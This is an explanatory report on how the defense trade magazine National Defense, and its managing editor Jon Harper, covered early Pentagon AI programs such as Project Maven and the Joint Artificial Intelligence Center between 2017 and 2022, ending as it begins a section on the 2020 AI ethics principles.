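# Jon Harper's Reporting on Early Pentagon AI in National Defense Magazine, 2017 to 2022

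## Who is Jon Harper, and what kind of magazine is National Defense?

Jon Harper is a journalist who covers the US military and the technology it buys. He was managing editor of National Defense, a monthly magazine published in Arlington, Virginia, by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a nonprofit whose members include military contractors. He is now editor-in-chief of DefenseScoop, a news site about Pentagon technology. Harper's years at the magazine overlap with the Pentagon's first large programs to put machine learning to military use, so its back issues show how the people who ran those programs, and those who sold to them, saw the work at the time.

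The first of the programs was Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. The Pentagon began it in April 2017 to apply machine learning to intelligence data, starting with drone video. Collecting such video is part of what the military calls intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the gathering of information by drones, satellites and other sensors. In *Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance Design for Great Power Competition*, Hoehn and Smagh (2020) told Congress that Maven had led the department's work on computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC, pronounced "jake") followed in June 2018 as the Pentagon's central AI office. According to the encyclopedia entry *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, it lasted until February 2022, when the Pentagon folded it into the larger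 Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed Maven and then the JAIC, according to his biography at the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

### Harper's career

The earliest firm record of Harper at National Defense is the magazine's *Magazine Nets Three Defense Media Awards*, a notice of the 2018 prizes that lists him as managing editor. Stew Magnuson had held that title since 2006, became acting editor in April 2017 and took over as editor in chief that September, according to Soldier Systems' *NDIA Names Stew Magnuson Editor of National Defense Magazine*. Harper therefore most likely became managing editor between the spring of 2017 and the 2018 awards, though he may have been writing for the magazine before that. The last dated record of him there is NDIA's *Three National Defense staffers win honors for their work* (2021),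 from October of that year, when he was still managing editor.

His prizes give some idea of what he wrote about. He won for naval coverage in 2018 and again in 2019, the second time with "Incoming: Can Aircraft Carriers Survive Hypersonic Weapons?", as reported in National Defense's *Magazine Staff Win Defense Media Awards*. In 2021 he won for land systems with a cover story on special operations in the Arctic, and was also nominated for in-depth reporting and for coverage of maintenance and repair. This is a generalist's record, and nothing in it marks him out as the magazine's AI specialist.

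Managing editors usually work on other people's articles, so Harper may have worked on AI articles that he did not write, though there is no way to tell which.

By July 2022 Harper had a byline at FedScoop, Scoop News Group's site about technology in the federal government. The group then launched DefenseScoop, which FedScoop described as "focused on the Pentagon and its pursuit of new capabilities," and made him its managing editor. He later became editor-in-chief, and DefenseScoop bylines still listed him with that title on stories published after May 23, 2026.

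AI seems to take up more of his work after the move. A version of his FedScoop author page from around the time DefenseScoop started lists eight stories, one of them labeled AI, about the Pentagon's trouble finding staff to test and evaluate AI systems. A later author page at DefenseScoop also lists eight, four of them labeled AI, including stories on wargaming and on protecting military AI from deception. Sixteen headlines are a small sample, and site editors choose the labels. Still, someone who knows Harper as a Pentagon AI reporter probably knows him from his later work.

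### The magazine and its owner

The Army Ordnance Association first published National Defense in July 1920, under the name Army Ordnance. The previous October, the association had gathered 500 charter members at a Maryland proving ground to watch demonstrations of new weapons. Most early readers were industrial engineers. National Defense's centenary retrospective on the association, *NDIA History Snapshots*, describes the magazine as a forum where industry and government exchanged information and opinions on military preparedness.

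The magazine sided with the arms industry. Between the world wars, as pacifism spread from Europe to the United States, it ran a series of editorials against the charge that arms makers were "merchants of death." During the Second World War it grew to 200 pages, most of them advertisements.

In December 2017, eight months after Maven began, NDIA (2017) reported more than 1,600 corporate members, more than 80,000 individual members and a headquarters staff of 70. Its president, Hawk Carlisle, was a retired Air Force general, and its new chief of staff was a former Army general. The membership includes people from government as well as contractors. In slides from 2007, NDIA counted more than 12,500 government members among its 42,500 individual members. The same slides include the slogan "The Voice of the Industrial Base" and list the magazine among the association's activities, along with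 symposia, exhibitions and "advocacy in Washington."

A 2019 version of NDIA's *Advertising* page gave *National Defense* a monthly readership of 72,538. A later version gave 51,427 audited subscribers as of December 2020, and NDIA's *National DEFENSE Magazine* gave an audited readership of 55,961 as of December 2023. The apparent drop after 2019 may mean little, since one copy can have several readers. NDIA told advertisers that these readers include many of the top decision-makers in government and industry. NDIA also hands out copies at its conferences, and by the time of the 2020 audit hundreds of bookstores were selling the magazine.

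Advertising pays for at least some of the magazine. NDIA tells potential advertisers that National Defense "positions your business for success." Its sales pages do not break down the magazine's income, so it is unclear how much comes from advertisers, subscribers and the association itself.

A company that sells AI to the Pentagon can belong to the association that owns the magazine, advertise in its pages, and meet customers at the conferences where NDIA gives the magazine away. The worry is that these ties can affect coverage even if nobody pressures an editor, because some stories will seem more natural than others to the magazine's staff.

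To the extent that the magazine has addressed its independence, it has offered only assurances. When the staff won their 2018 prizes, Carlisle said that he received many compliments on the magazine's "solid reporting and objective journalism." In *National defense is not a political issue*, a column for the magazine, he also called the association an "honest broker" that brings government, industry and academia together. In the next paragraph he called it a non-partisan voice supporting the industrial base. An honest broker is supposed to be fair to all three, whereas a voice for the industrial base speaks for one of them. NDIA's award notices and sales pages don't mention a written policy on editorial independence or any separation between the newsroom and the advocacy staff, though such a policy may exist.

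Some evidence suggests that the magazine does not simply print what its owners' members want to hear. In 2021 the Defence Media Awards honored Sandra Erwin, a former editor in chief, with a citation that said she had "elevated an association house publication beyond what most readers would expect." The citation praises Erwin but implies that most readers expect less of house publications. Harper's prize-winning carrier story is also evidence of independence, since few shipbuilders would have chosen the question in its headline. It is harder to rule out a subtler influence on which questions the staff think to ask.

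### What a trade magazine sees and what it may miss

National Defense is part of the defense trade press, which is written mainly for people who work in, sell to or oversee the military. A rival, Defense Daily, lists its subjects as program milestones, funding shifts, policy changes, new technology and contract awards. Most of this is too dull for a general newspaper, but suppliers need it to know what the Pentagon will buy, when, and with what money.

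Trade reporting is also useful to anyone who later wants to know what happened, because a budget line is a firmer commitment than a general's claim that a program is transformative. Congressional analysts evidently see its value. Hoehn and Smagh cite an article in the trade title C4ISRNET for their description of what Maven's algorithms do, and they cite Defense News, another trade title, for their figure of 22 terabytes of data collected by the Pentagon each day in 2017.

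The trade press's other advantage is access to officials, and National Defense has more of it than most because its owner, the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), hosts events where they speak. Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opened one NDIA symposium on linking the services' command systems, which the association promised would bring together industry and military leaders. A reporter at such an event can hear a program's manager describe its problems in some technical detail, but the manager has decided what to tell a room full of vendors.

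When Magnuson became editor in chief in September 2017, he said the important question was whether the military could take advantage of robotics, artificial intelligence and other fast-moving fields "while being hampered by an antiquated acquisition system." This is real criticism of the Pentagon, and contractors make it too. It rests on the assumption that the military should have the technology and that the problem is whatever is holding it up. Magnuson's own prize-winner of 2019, "Defense Community Slow to Grasp Potential of Quantum-Based Tech," also treats delay as the problem. A magazine staff that works from this assumption will be quick to notice delay, but it has less reason to ask whether a system ought to exist, whom it might hurt, or what the engineers building it think of the job.

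According to an unsigned National Defense text on military AI, every issue of the magazine in the past decade had mentioned autonomous systems. The text also says that military leaders "currently" insist humans will decide when to pull the trigger. The word "currently" may mean the writer was not sure the assurance would last, which would suggest the magazine could be mildly skeptical of military leaders' claims.

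The technology site Gizmodo broke the best-known story about Maven on March 6, 2018, when it reported that Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone video. Vanian (2018), in *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*, credited Gizmodo and got the company's confirmation for Fortune. This one case does not establish a blind spot at National Defense, and because of secrecy, hardly any reporter could have covered much of what the magazine left out about Maven at the time. According to a Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the project became exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests soon after the Google controversy, and its budget is classified. Manson got her account through hundreds of interviews. Some of the funding was public for a while, since Hoehn and Smagh reported an appropriation of $221 million for Maven in fiscal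 2020.

### Which articles are Harper's

The award notices confirm that Harper wrote two National Defense articles, but neither is about AI. In the copies that circulate, the magazine's AI articles carry either a colleague's byline or none. Yasmin Tadjdeh, its senior editor, wrote the "Algorithmic Warfare" column, which shares its name with Maven's formal title and covered the JAIC in 2019. A January 2018 article on surveillance data is the most promising lead to Harper's own early coverage, but it appears without a byline.

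*China Matching Pentagon Spending on AI* reports a Georgetown University study's estimate that the Chinese military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-enabled systems, about as much as the Pentagon. Harper probably wrote the article for National Defense, since its subject and style would suit both, but the copy in the commercial archive vLex doesn't name him or the magazine, so the attribution is unconfirmed.

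| Article | Outlet and date | Author | About AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Incoming: Can Aircraft Carriers Survive Hypersonic Weapons?" | National Defense, by October 2019 | Harper | No |
| Cover story on special operations in the Arctic | National Defense, May 2021 | Harper | No |
| "DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation" | FedScoop, about 2022 | Harper | Yes |
| Article on surveillance data | National Defense, January 2018 | No byline shown | Yes |
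| "Algorithmic Warfare" column on the JAIC | National Defense, 2019 | Tadjdeh | Yes |
| "China Matching Pentagon Spending on AI" | No outlet or date shown | No byline shown | Yes |

No complete National Defense article credited to Harper, on AI or any other subject, was available for study. He may well have written some of the unsigned pieces, since an archive can easily drop a byline that appeared in print. It is safer to credit those pieces to the magazine and attribute to Harper only the articles that carry his name.

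A trade reporter's article consists largely of what officials and executives told him. Even if an article is definitely Harper's, their confidence or unease about military AI is no guide to his own views.

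## What did the magazine report about Project Maven's early years?

National Defense covered Project Maven in "Artificial Intelligence to Sort Through ISR Data Glut," published on January 16, 2018. The article has no byline but may be Harper's. It reported that the Pentagon had more than 11,000 drones, which recorded hundreds of thousands of hours of video a year, and presented machine learning as the way to handle that volume. The main source was Shanahan, Maven's director, speaking at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia.

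The article's other sources came from industry, including Will Rorrer of Harris, a defense contractor. NV5 Geospatial Software's *Artificial Intelligence to Sort Through ISR Data Glut* (2018) is a two-line notice on a company website about Rorrer's appearance in the article, apparently posted to publicize the mention in National Defense.

Shanahan's remarks probably come from Nvidia's Washington conference in early November 2017. He told the audience there that analysts stared at video for six to eleven hours at a time, "doing the same thing photographic interpreters were doing in World War II," as AIwire's *Algorithms at War* (2017) reported. Nvidia paid for an article about the speech, *AI and Machine Learning to Revolutionize U.S. Intelligence Community* (2017), which quotes him as saying, "More people are not the answer; better tools are the answer." Shanahan may have been right, but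 his account of the problem suited Nvidia, which sells those tools.

This account was also the standard one. At Maven's launch, Breaking Defense (2017) described "a flood of data that's overwhelming human analysts" and assured readers that the project was not Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

### How the first software worked

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Maven with a memo, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He asked for software that would detect objects in drone video, classify them and alert analysts, at first for the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). He planned for the project to cover other kinds of intelligence later.

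The work began with people labeling images, because a detection model learns from examples in which someone has marked and named each truck or person. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran Maven day to day, said in 2017 that the team was concentrating on 38 classes of object, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Allen (2017) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that people had labeled more than 150,000 images by December and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. The model needed that many because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, or through a poorer camera.

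The team then used the labeled images to train a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network predicts what an image contains, and the training software compares the prediction with the human label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can detect trucks in footage that nobody has labeled. This process takes a great deal of computing, and the Pentagon's ordinary systems were practically useless for it, so Maven built its own clusters of graphics processors.

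In the field, the software ran on the computers that received a drone's video. It drew a box around each object, labeled it and tracked it across the screen. The team linked the software to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that calculated each object's coordinates and showed its location on a map, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). An analyst watched the boxes and corrected the wrong ones, which helped the team improve the model. During the first deployment, the team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days.

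Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

### How well it worked

Early reports were very positive. In December 2017 the software began analyzing video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. It identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time after a few days and about 80 percent after just over a week, according to Government Executive. Allen reported "strong praise" from the analysts who used it and called Maven's success "frankly incredible." He said it cost about $70 million.

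The accuracy percentages are less informative than they seem because a single figure doesn't show whether a detector drew boxes around nothing or missed people who were there. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for how well people did the same job.

Manson's book describes a much worse start. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) writes that Maven sent its first algorithms to Somalia, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. Manson gave one of the reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software processed each video frame separately, so its detections flickered on and off. It also marked everything it could find, which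 the analysts disliked.

Maven then sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit with them, and the analysts began to find uses for the software. During one live raid it picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

This account is hard to reconcile with the 2017 reports. Government Executive placed the first deployment in the Middle East, and Somalia is in Africa, so the two accounts may describe different sites, or officials may have been vague about the location. The percentages may also measure different things. But the 2017 figures cover little more than a week, and the story relies on interviews with the general in charge, while Manson conducted hundreds of interviews, including many with other people. Her account is therefore better evidence of whether the operators found the software useful.

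Shanahan had already described some of the trouble publicly in December 2017, when he said that the deployment site had more scrub, fewer buildings and different animals than the team's training video. He presented this as something to fix in the first five days, but it proved to be a lasting weakness. The military later took algorithms that had worked in the desert and tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green, and accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognize tanks, or objects in snow, until their makers retrained them on new images.

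Maven had more video than analysts could watch but too little that it could use for training, so "data glut" is only half right. Allen reported that a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone collected, and that nobody ever looked at most of the rest. Manson says that several years of stored footage proved unusable, but some of the archive must have been useful, because Government Executive reported that the team had trained on thousands of hours of archived video. Volunteers from the armed services labeled the images inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labeling alone.

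AI therefore shifted some of the tedious work from watching video to labeling it. A detector that marks everything also gives analysts more to review, at least until someone tunes it.

### Sorting video or finding targets?

The headline's verb, "sort," doesn't describe what the military would do with the results. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, Manson says that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use AI to target people and objects. She told Hendrix that people said in public that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Cukor was a little more careful in 2017, when he said that AI would not select a target in combat "any time soon."

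There is some reason for caution about Manson's claim, because the founders described their intentions to her after Maven had become a targeting system, and people like to think they foresaw a success. She also told The Wire China that for several years the word "targeting" did not come up even in internal discussions. Her account of what Cukor wanted from Google is less likely to reflect hindsight, since Google had left the project before the targeting system existed. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said he wanted "a kind of Google Earth for war," a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it.

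A reporter in January 2018 could have known quite a lot of this in outline. The previous May, Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017) had reported that the Pentagon wanted computers "leading the hunt" for Islamic State militants by the end of the year. The December report on the first deployment described the link to Minotaur, whose coordinates help a crew strike a truck as well as helping an analyst follow it. It also mentioned a plan to run the algorithms on the drones themselves, which Manson counts among the things the public did not know. At the Nvidia conference, Shanahan said that the Pentagon "should not buy another weapons system without AI," which goes well beyond sorting video.

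Allen had explained the connection by December 21, 2017. He wrote that counting cars was low-stakes work, but that drone video can also help the military decide whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. He also warned that an enemy could fool image-recognition software with changes invisible to the human eye, or corrupt the data it learned from. All of this was published almost four weeks before the National Defense article. A reporter who had read it could have asked whether Maven's detections would be used in strikes, and what happened when they were wrong.

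It would be unfair to expect a magazine writer on a monthly deadline to have uncovered the unplugged software in Somalia or the founders' private ambitions. Manson spent almost a year trying to persuade Cukor to speak to her. Official documents became more open within a few years. The U.S. Department of Defense's budget papers for fiscal 2020 list people, vehicles and weapons among the objects Maven's software detects. In June 2020, Smagh, writing for the Congressional Research Service, told Congress that the Pentagon had suggested such tools could supply "more time-sensitive targeting data" and reduce civilian casualties.

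### Google's withdrawal

Google's role became public seven weeks after the National Defense article. Details had already spread among its employees, according to C4ISRNet's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative*. Many of them protested against taking any part in what they called "the business of war," and in 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract. It also published AI principles, two years before the Pentagon adopted its own, and promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Kraus notes that the company dropped that promise less than seven years later.

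The protesters at Google objected to helping the Pentagon fight, not to the claim that it had too much video. Readers who knew Maven only as a solution to a data glut would have had trouble understanding the protest. That gap in the coverage matters even by a trade magazine's standards, since its readers need to know whether a supplier is likely to withdraw. No outsider could have predicted the revolt at Google specifically, but Allen had written in December that technology companies had been wary of national security work since Edward Snowden's leaks and Donald Trump's election.

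Some of Maven's staff thought the protests had led to deaths. When a US drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, a member of the team wrote that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This claim cannot be checked. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how."

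They disagree about whether better detection mainly prevents mistaken strikes or mainly makes more strikes possible. Manson has figures only for how many strikes are possible. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told her that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that adding large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had raised it to five thousand. These figures don't show how many strikes were mistakes, but the increase in capacity they describe is very different from the "time to think" that Shanahan offered analysts in 2017.

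Maven continued after Google left. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. A startup, Xnor.ai, then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended the work. Cukor went to Palantir, a data-analysis company then losing ground at the Pentagon, for the map he had wanted from Google.

### Maven by 2026

Palantir's map became Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds and helps users find and strike targets. In 2024 the company won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By 2026 every branch of the US military had it, American forces had used it in the war against Iran, and Poland was buying it (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making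 with AI*).

Harper certainly wrote one article about Maven, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), but he wrote it for DefenseScoop, more than eight years after the National Defense piece. He took the figure in the headline from a Pentagon official at DefenseTalks, a conference hosted by DefenseScoop.

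## How did the magazine cover the JAIC and the market for military AI?

By the summer of 2018, Maven was one of about 600 AI projects at the Pentagon, according to Futurism. The Pentagon created the JAIC that June to coordinate these projects and get more of them into use.

*National Defense* covered the new JAIC in Yasmin Tadjdeh's "Algorithmic Warfare" column. In 2019, she wrote in *Joint AI Center Linking Services, Industry* that the center was still in its infancy but "already making waves throughout the Pentagon."

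Tadjdeh reported the case for the center that its director, Jack Shanahan, made at a conference held by AFCEA International, an association for military communications and electronics. He said that the Pentagon had "too many pilots, too many prototypes" and too much research that never reached the troops. Each team built something to order and didn't share what it had learned with the next. Shanahan hoped the center would get AI across the gap between a working prototype and a product in regular use, which people in the defense business call the "Valley of Death."

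### What the center was for

In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, whose members came from business, universities and nonprofits, recommended "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense and no relation to the general, created the JAIC in a memo dated June 27, 2018, which the law firm Covington (2018) summarized for government contractors. He gave the center four tasks: to run large AI projects on urgent problems that the services shared, to build a common stock of data and tools, to work with industry and other partners, and to help write standards for AI, a task that later included carrying out the ethical principles.

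The memo also required the services to coordinate with the center on any AI effort costing more than $15 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) described this as "oversight over almost all service and defense agency AI efforts." But Shanahan (2019) explained in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his written testimony for a Senate hearing that March, that the center would not control the projects or their funding. Instead, it would press the services to use common tools, share lessons and test their software properly.

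The center ran the large projects, called national mission initiatives, with teams that included specialists on rotation from across the department. The services and military commands led smaller ones, called component mission initiatives, and the center offered funding, software and advice.

The JAIC's first two national initiatives were disaster relief and predictive maintenance. The disaster relief software mapped fires and floods. In predictive maintenance, engineers train software on maintenance data to recognize signs of a coming failure, so that mechanics can replace the part before it breaks. The center began with H-60 helicopters because there was enough data to train on and the Pentagon could define what counted as a good return.

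Michael Brown described an earlier trial at the same hearing. He ran the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies. His team had tested a commercial product on the E-3 Sentry, a radar plane, by comparing the product's predictions with what had happened to the parts. Early results suggested the product could cut unscheduled maintenance by 28 percent across six of the plane's subsystems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021). The Air Force had not yet seen that reduction.

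In December 2018, Breaking Defense described these first projects with the line "No Terminators here." That was true at the time, but the center was already considering combat uses. In his March testimony, Shanahan mentioned a planned initiative on operations against "peer and near-peer competitors," which in practice means China and Russia. In an interview after the center's first year, published by the Combating Terrorism Center as *A View from the CT Foxhole*, he said the Pentagon was trying AI on lower-risk work first. He also listed targeting and "sensor-to-shooter" systems, which pass what a sensor finds to whoever will fire on it, among the problems the center was beginning to study.

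It was unclear whether the JAIC controlled Maven. Under Patrick Shanahan's memo, the JAIC would take over the project, according to Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018). In March 2019, General Shanahan listed Maven's work under one of the center's own initiatives. Two months later, the center's chief scientist, Jill Crisman, spoke at a conference. Air & Space Forces Magazine's report on the conference, *DOD's New AI Center Ramps Up* (2019), described Maven as a component initiative that would stay with the Pentagon's intelligence office. Tadjdeh quoted General Shanahan as "very comfortable with the relationship between Maven and JAIC," which leaves open who was in charge.

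### Staff and budget

Tadjdeh reported that the JAIC had become "fully operational" in November 2018. It had 30 people in December and still had 30 in March 2019, when Shanahan expected it to have more than 50 within five months. The staff were on loan from other parts of the Pentagon, and the center would get no permanent posts until fiscal 2020. In May, Crisman said it still had to set up many of its processes.

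The center had received less than $90 million by March 2019, when the White House asked Congress for $208 million for fiscal 2020. FedScoop's *White House looks to fund DOD's Joint AI Center* noted that this was about half of the $414 million the Pentagon had first projected. Inside Defense's *Pentagon seeks nearly $1 billion for AI, machine learning* gave the request as $268 million. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $208.8 million for research, so the $268 million may include money from other accounts.

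The same document shows only $34 million a year for 2021 through 2024. That figure was probably a placeholder, but it shows how unsettled the center's future was. Inside Defense reported that Congress gave the center $242 million for fiscal 2020 and that the Pentagon asked for $290 million for 2021. Even then, the center had less to spend on AI than DARPA, the Pentagon's long-range research agency, which planned to invest $459 million, according to the White House's *President Trump's FY 2021 Budget Commits to Double Investments in Key Industries*.

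In 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin promised the center $1.5 billion over five years, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Defense Secretary Says JAIC to Get $1.5B in Next Five Years*. That averages $300 million a year, only slightly more than the request for 2021.

Tadjdeh, writing for the magazine, and FedScoop both covered the center in 2019, when it was small and relied on borrowed staff. Tadjdeh opened with the stir it was causing and its director's account of why the Pentagon needed it. FedScoop opened with its funding and reported the $414 million projection and the borrowed staff within a few paragraphs. A company deciding whether to pursue the center's business would have learned more from FedScoop.

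The two kinds of story also introduce Maven differently. Tadjdeh called it the Pentagon's "AI pathfinder effort," and Shanahan also used "pathfinder" in his Senate testimony. Military Times and Air & Space Forces Magazine both called it "controversial," and Breaking Defense called it "infamous." Air & Space Forces Magazine also belongs to an association, so ownership alone doesn't explain Tadjdeh's gentler wording.

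### What companies and officials wanted from each other

Companies first needed the military's data. A firm can't train software to predict engine failures without records of past failures, and those records sat in separate databases, often in incompatible formats and sometimes restricted by classification rules. Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer and Shanahan's boss, told a House subcommittee in December 2018 that data would be the problem "hitting us over and over again," as Breaking Defense reported. Shanahan later also cited disputes over who owned the data and how to protect intellectual property.

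The JAIC's Joint Common Foundation was a shared online platform where developers could find data and tools and build and test software. It was meant to let a small company start work without first negotiating with every office that held a useful database.

Companies also wanted to be paid sooner. Brown told the senators that a startup often runs out of money before the Pentagon can award it an ordinary contract. His unit used a looser legal authority to sign companies within 60 days, and aimed to have a prototype in the field within two years. If the prototype worked, the JAIC would help arrange a larger contract open to all the services. The unit had signed 103 companies this way since 2016, 43 of them new to defense work. In the defense act for fiscal 2021, Congress gave the JAIC authority to make its own purchases, according to Crowell & Moring's *Advancing America's Dominance in AI* (2021).

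Officials wanted products that already existed. In cybersecurity, the center began by surveying the products on sale and planned to test them to help military offices decide what to buy and find out what was missing. Shanahan also hoped to hire people from technology companies, and spoke of "bonds of trust with AI leaders in industry and academia."

Trust was a delicate subject less than a year after the protests at Google. Brown argued that ethics got too much of the blame for the distance between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, and that the real obstacle was "misaligned economics." He had some evidence, since plenty of good companies competed for his contracts. But companies that apply for military work are the ones least likely to object to it, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to the views of companies like Google, which gave up a military contract.

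Most of the evidence about what companies wanted comes from officials who were trying to attract them. One exception comes from Graham Gilmer, an executive at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, who attended the center's first industry day in November 2018. More than 600 other people from some 380 companies and academic institutions also attended. Gilmer told Breaking Defense that officials were "not just looking to traditional defense contractors" and had even mentioned one-person startups.

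In 2020 the center's largest award went to Booz Allen. It was worth $800 million over five years and covered AI for combat operations, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Deloitte, another big consulting firm, won a four-year, $106 million contract for the Joint Common Foundation. Small companies may have received some of the work as subcontractors, but the two main contracts went to firms that already knew how to sell to the government.

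### How big was the market?

Estimates of the market's size varied widely by source. In its fiscal 2020 budget request, the Pentagon put its AI spending at $927 million. Cornillie (2019), in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, searched the research part of the same request for Bloomberg Government, a firm that sells market analysis to contractors. Using five search terms, including "machine learning" and "neural network," he found 346 items worth $4 billion. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" raised the total to $7.9 billion.

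A search for Cornillie's five terms had found only $1.4 billion a year earlier, and he doubted that AI research had actually tripled. More than 70 of the items had no recognizable AI component in the previous budget. Some of those programs may have added machine learning, but others had probably just added the words, a practice he called "AI-washing." A keyword search counts a program's whole budget even if AI is a small part of it, so the $4 billion is best read as the total budget of programs that mentioned AI.

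Later estimates vary just as widely. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* cites a Congressional Research Service figure for unclassified Pentagon investment, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon to spend $874 million on artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* covers the fiscal 2022 request. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly U.S. agencies are increasing their investments in AI* compares Bloomberg Government's government-wide projection with a much lower total from Deltek, another market-research firm.

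| What the estimate covers | Year | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request, its own count | Fiscal 2020 | $927 million | FedScoop |
| Pentagon research items matching five AI terms | Fiscal 2020 | $4 billion | Cornillie |
| Pentagon AI contracts | Fiscal 2020 | $1.4 billion | *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* |
| Identifiable federal AI spending | 2020 | Nearly $1 billion | VentureBeat |
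| Unclassified Pentagon AI investment, proposed | Fiscal 2021 | $2.5 billion | The Cipher Brief |
| Federal AI research and development, projected | 2021 | Over $6 billion | VentureBeat |
| Pentagon request | Fiscal 2022 | $874 million | Military & Aerospace Electronics |

Anyone comparing the United States with China has to pick one of these numbers, as the unsigned article *China Matching Pentagon Spending on AI* does in its headline. The article probably ran in National Defense, because the website of CSET, the Georgetown University center whose study it describes, links to a story about that study in the magazine.

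CSET presented the article's figure for Chinese spending, more than $1.6 billion a year, as a minimum. Its analysts used public contracts awarded between April and November 2020, about 1.9 percent of which involved AI or autonomy. The article included their warning that true spending was probably higher.

"Matching" is harder to defend. The study's full range for Chinese spending was $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, compared with $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI at the Pentagon, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*. Those figures put China ahead, but the Pentagon also spent between $1.7 billion and $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. If those count, the United States was probably ahead. The second comparison seems fairer because the Chinese contracts included autonomy. In a talk summarized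 in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Michael Page of CSET had himself cautioned that direct comparisons between countries can mislead because government spending plays a different role in each.

By 2026 the Pentagon accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value of federal AI contracts, or $90.7 billion, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026). Potential value is what the government would pay if it used every contract in full, so actual spending may be far lower.

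### The merger and what came of the center

Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps took over from Shanahan in October 2020. In March 2021 he announced that the Joint Common Foundation was live and that the services had begun using it, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *JAIC's Joint Common Foundation Reaches Initial Operating Capability, Director Says* (2021). In February 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC into the CDAO, along with the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists) and the office of the chief data officer.

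In *AI Insight Forum*, his testimony to a group of senators after he retired, Shanahan (2023) said the Pentagon had made "demonstrable progress" since Maven began but still struggled to expand AI projects beyond their first users. Tadjdeh had reported much the same complaint four years earlier, when the center was supposed to fix the problem. Shanahan had good reason to speak well of an office he had built, which makes his admission more credible, but he was also asking for a substantial increase in AI funding, and an unsolved problem helped his case.

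He blamed the trouble partly on old computer systems and badly managed data, and partly on the habit of attaching AI to older weapons as a "sidecar." He wanted the services to plan for AI when they first design a system. He called the merger "laudable" but thought it was time to review how the CDAO divided its effort between deploying technology itself and giving the services what they needed to deploy it. Whatever the balance, he said, the CDAO should start with the most pressing problems of the commands that run military operations.

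## How did the defense trade press report the 2020 AI ethical principles?

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI in a memo of February 21, 2020, and the Pentagon announced them three days later. Trade reporters covered the story quickly, and one report noted changes in the wording that general newspapers missed, but the trade coverage of the announcement gave critics little space. *National Defense* turned to the subject in November, in an article that Harper certainly wrote.

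### Where the principles came from

The principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, then chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, asked the board for principles in 2018, according to *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020).

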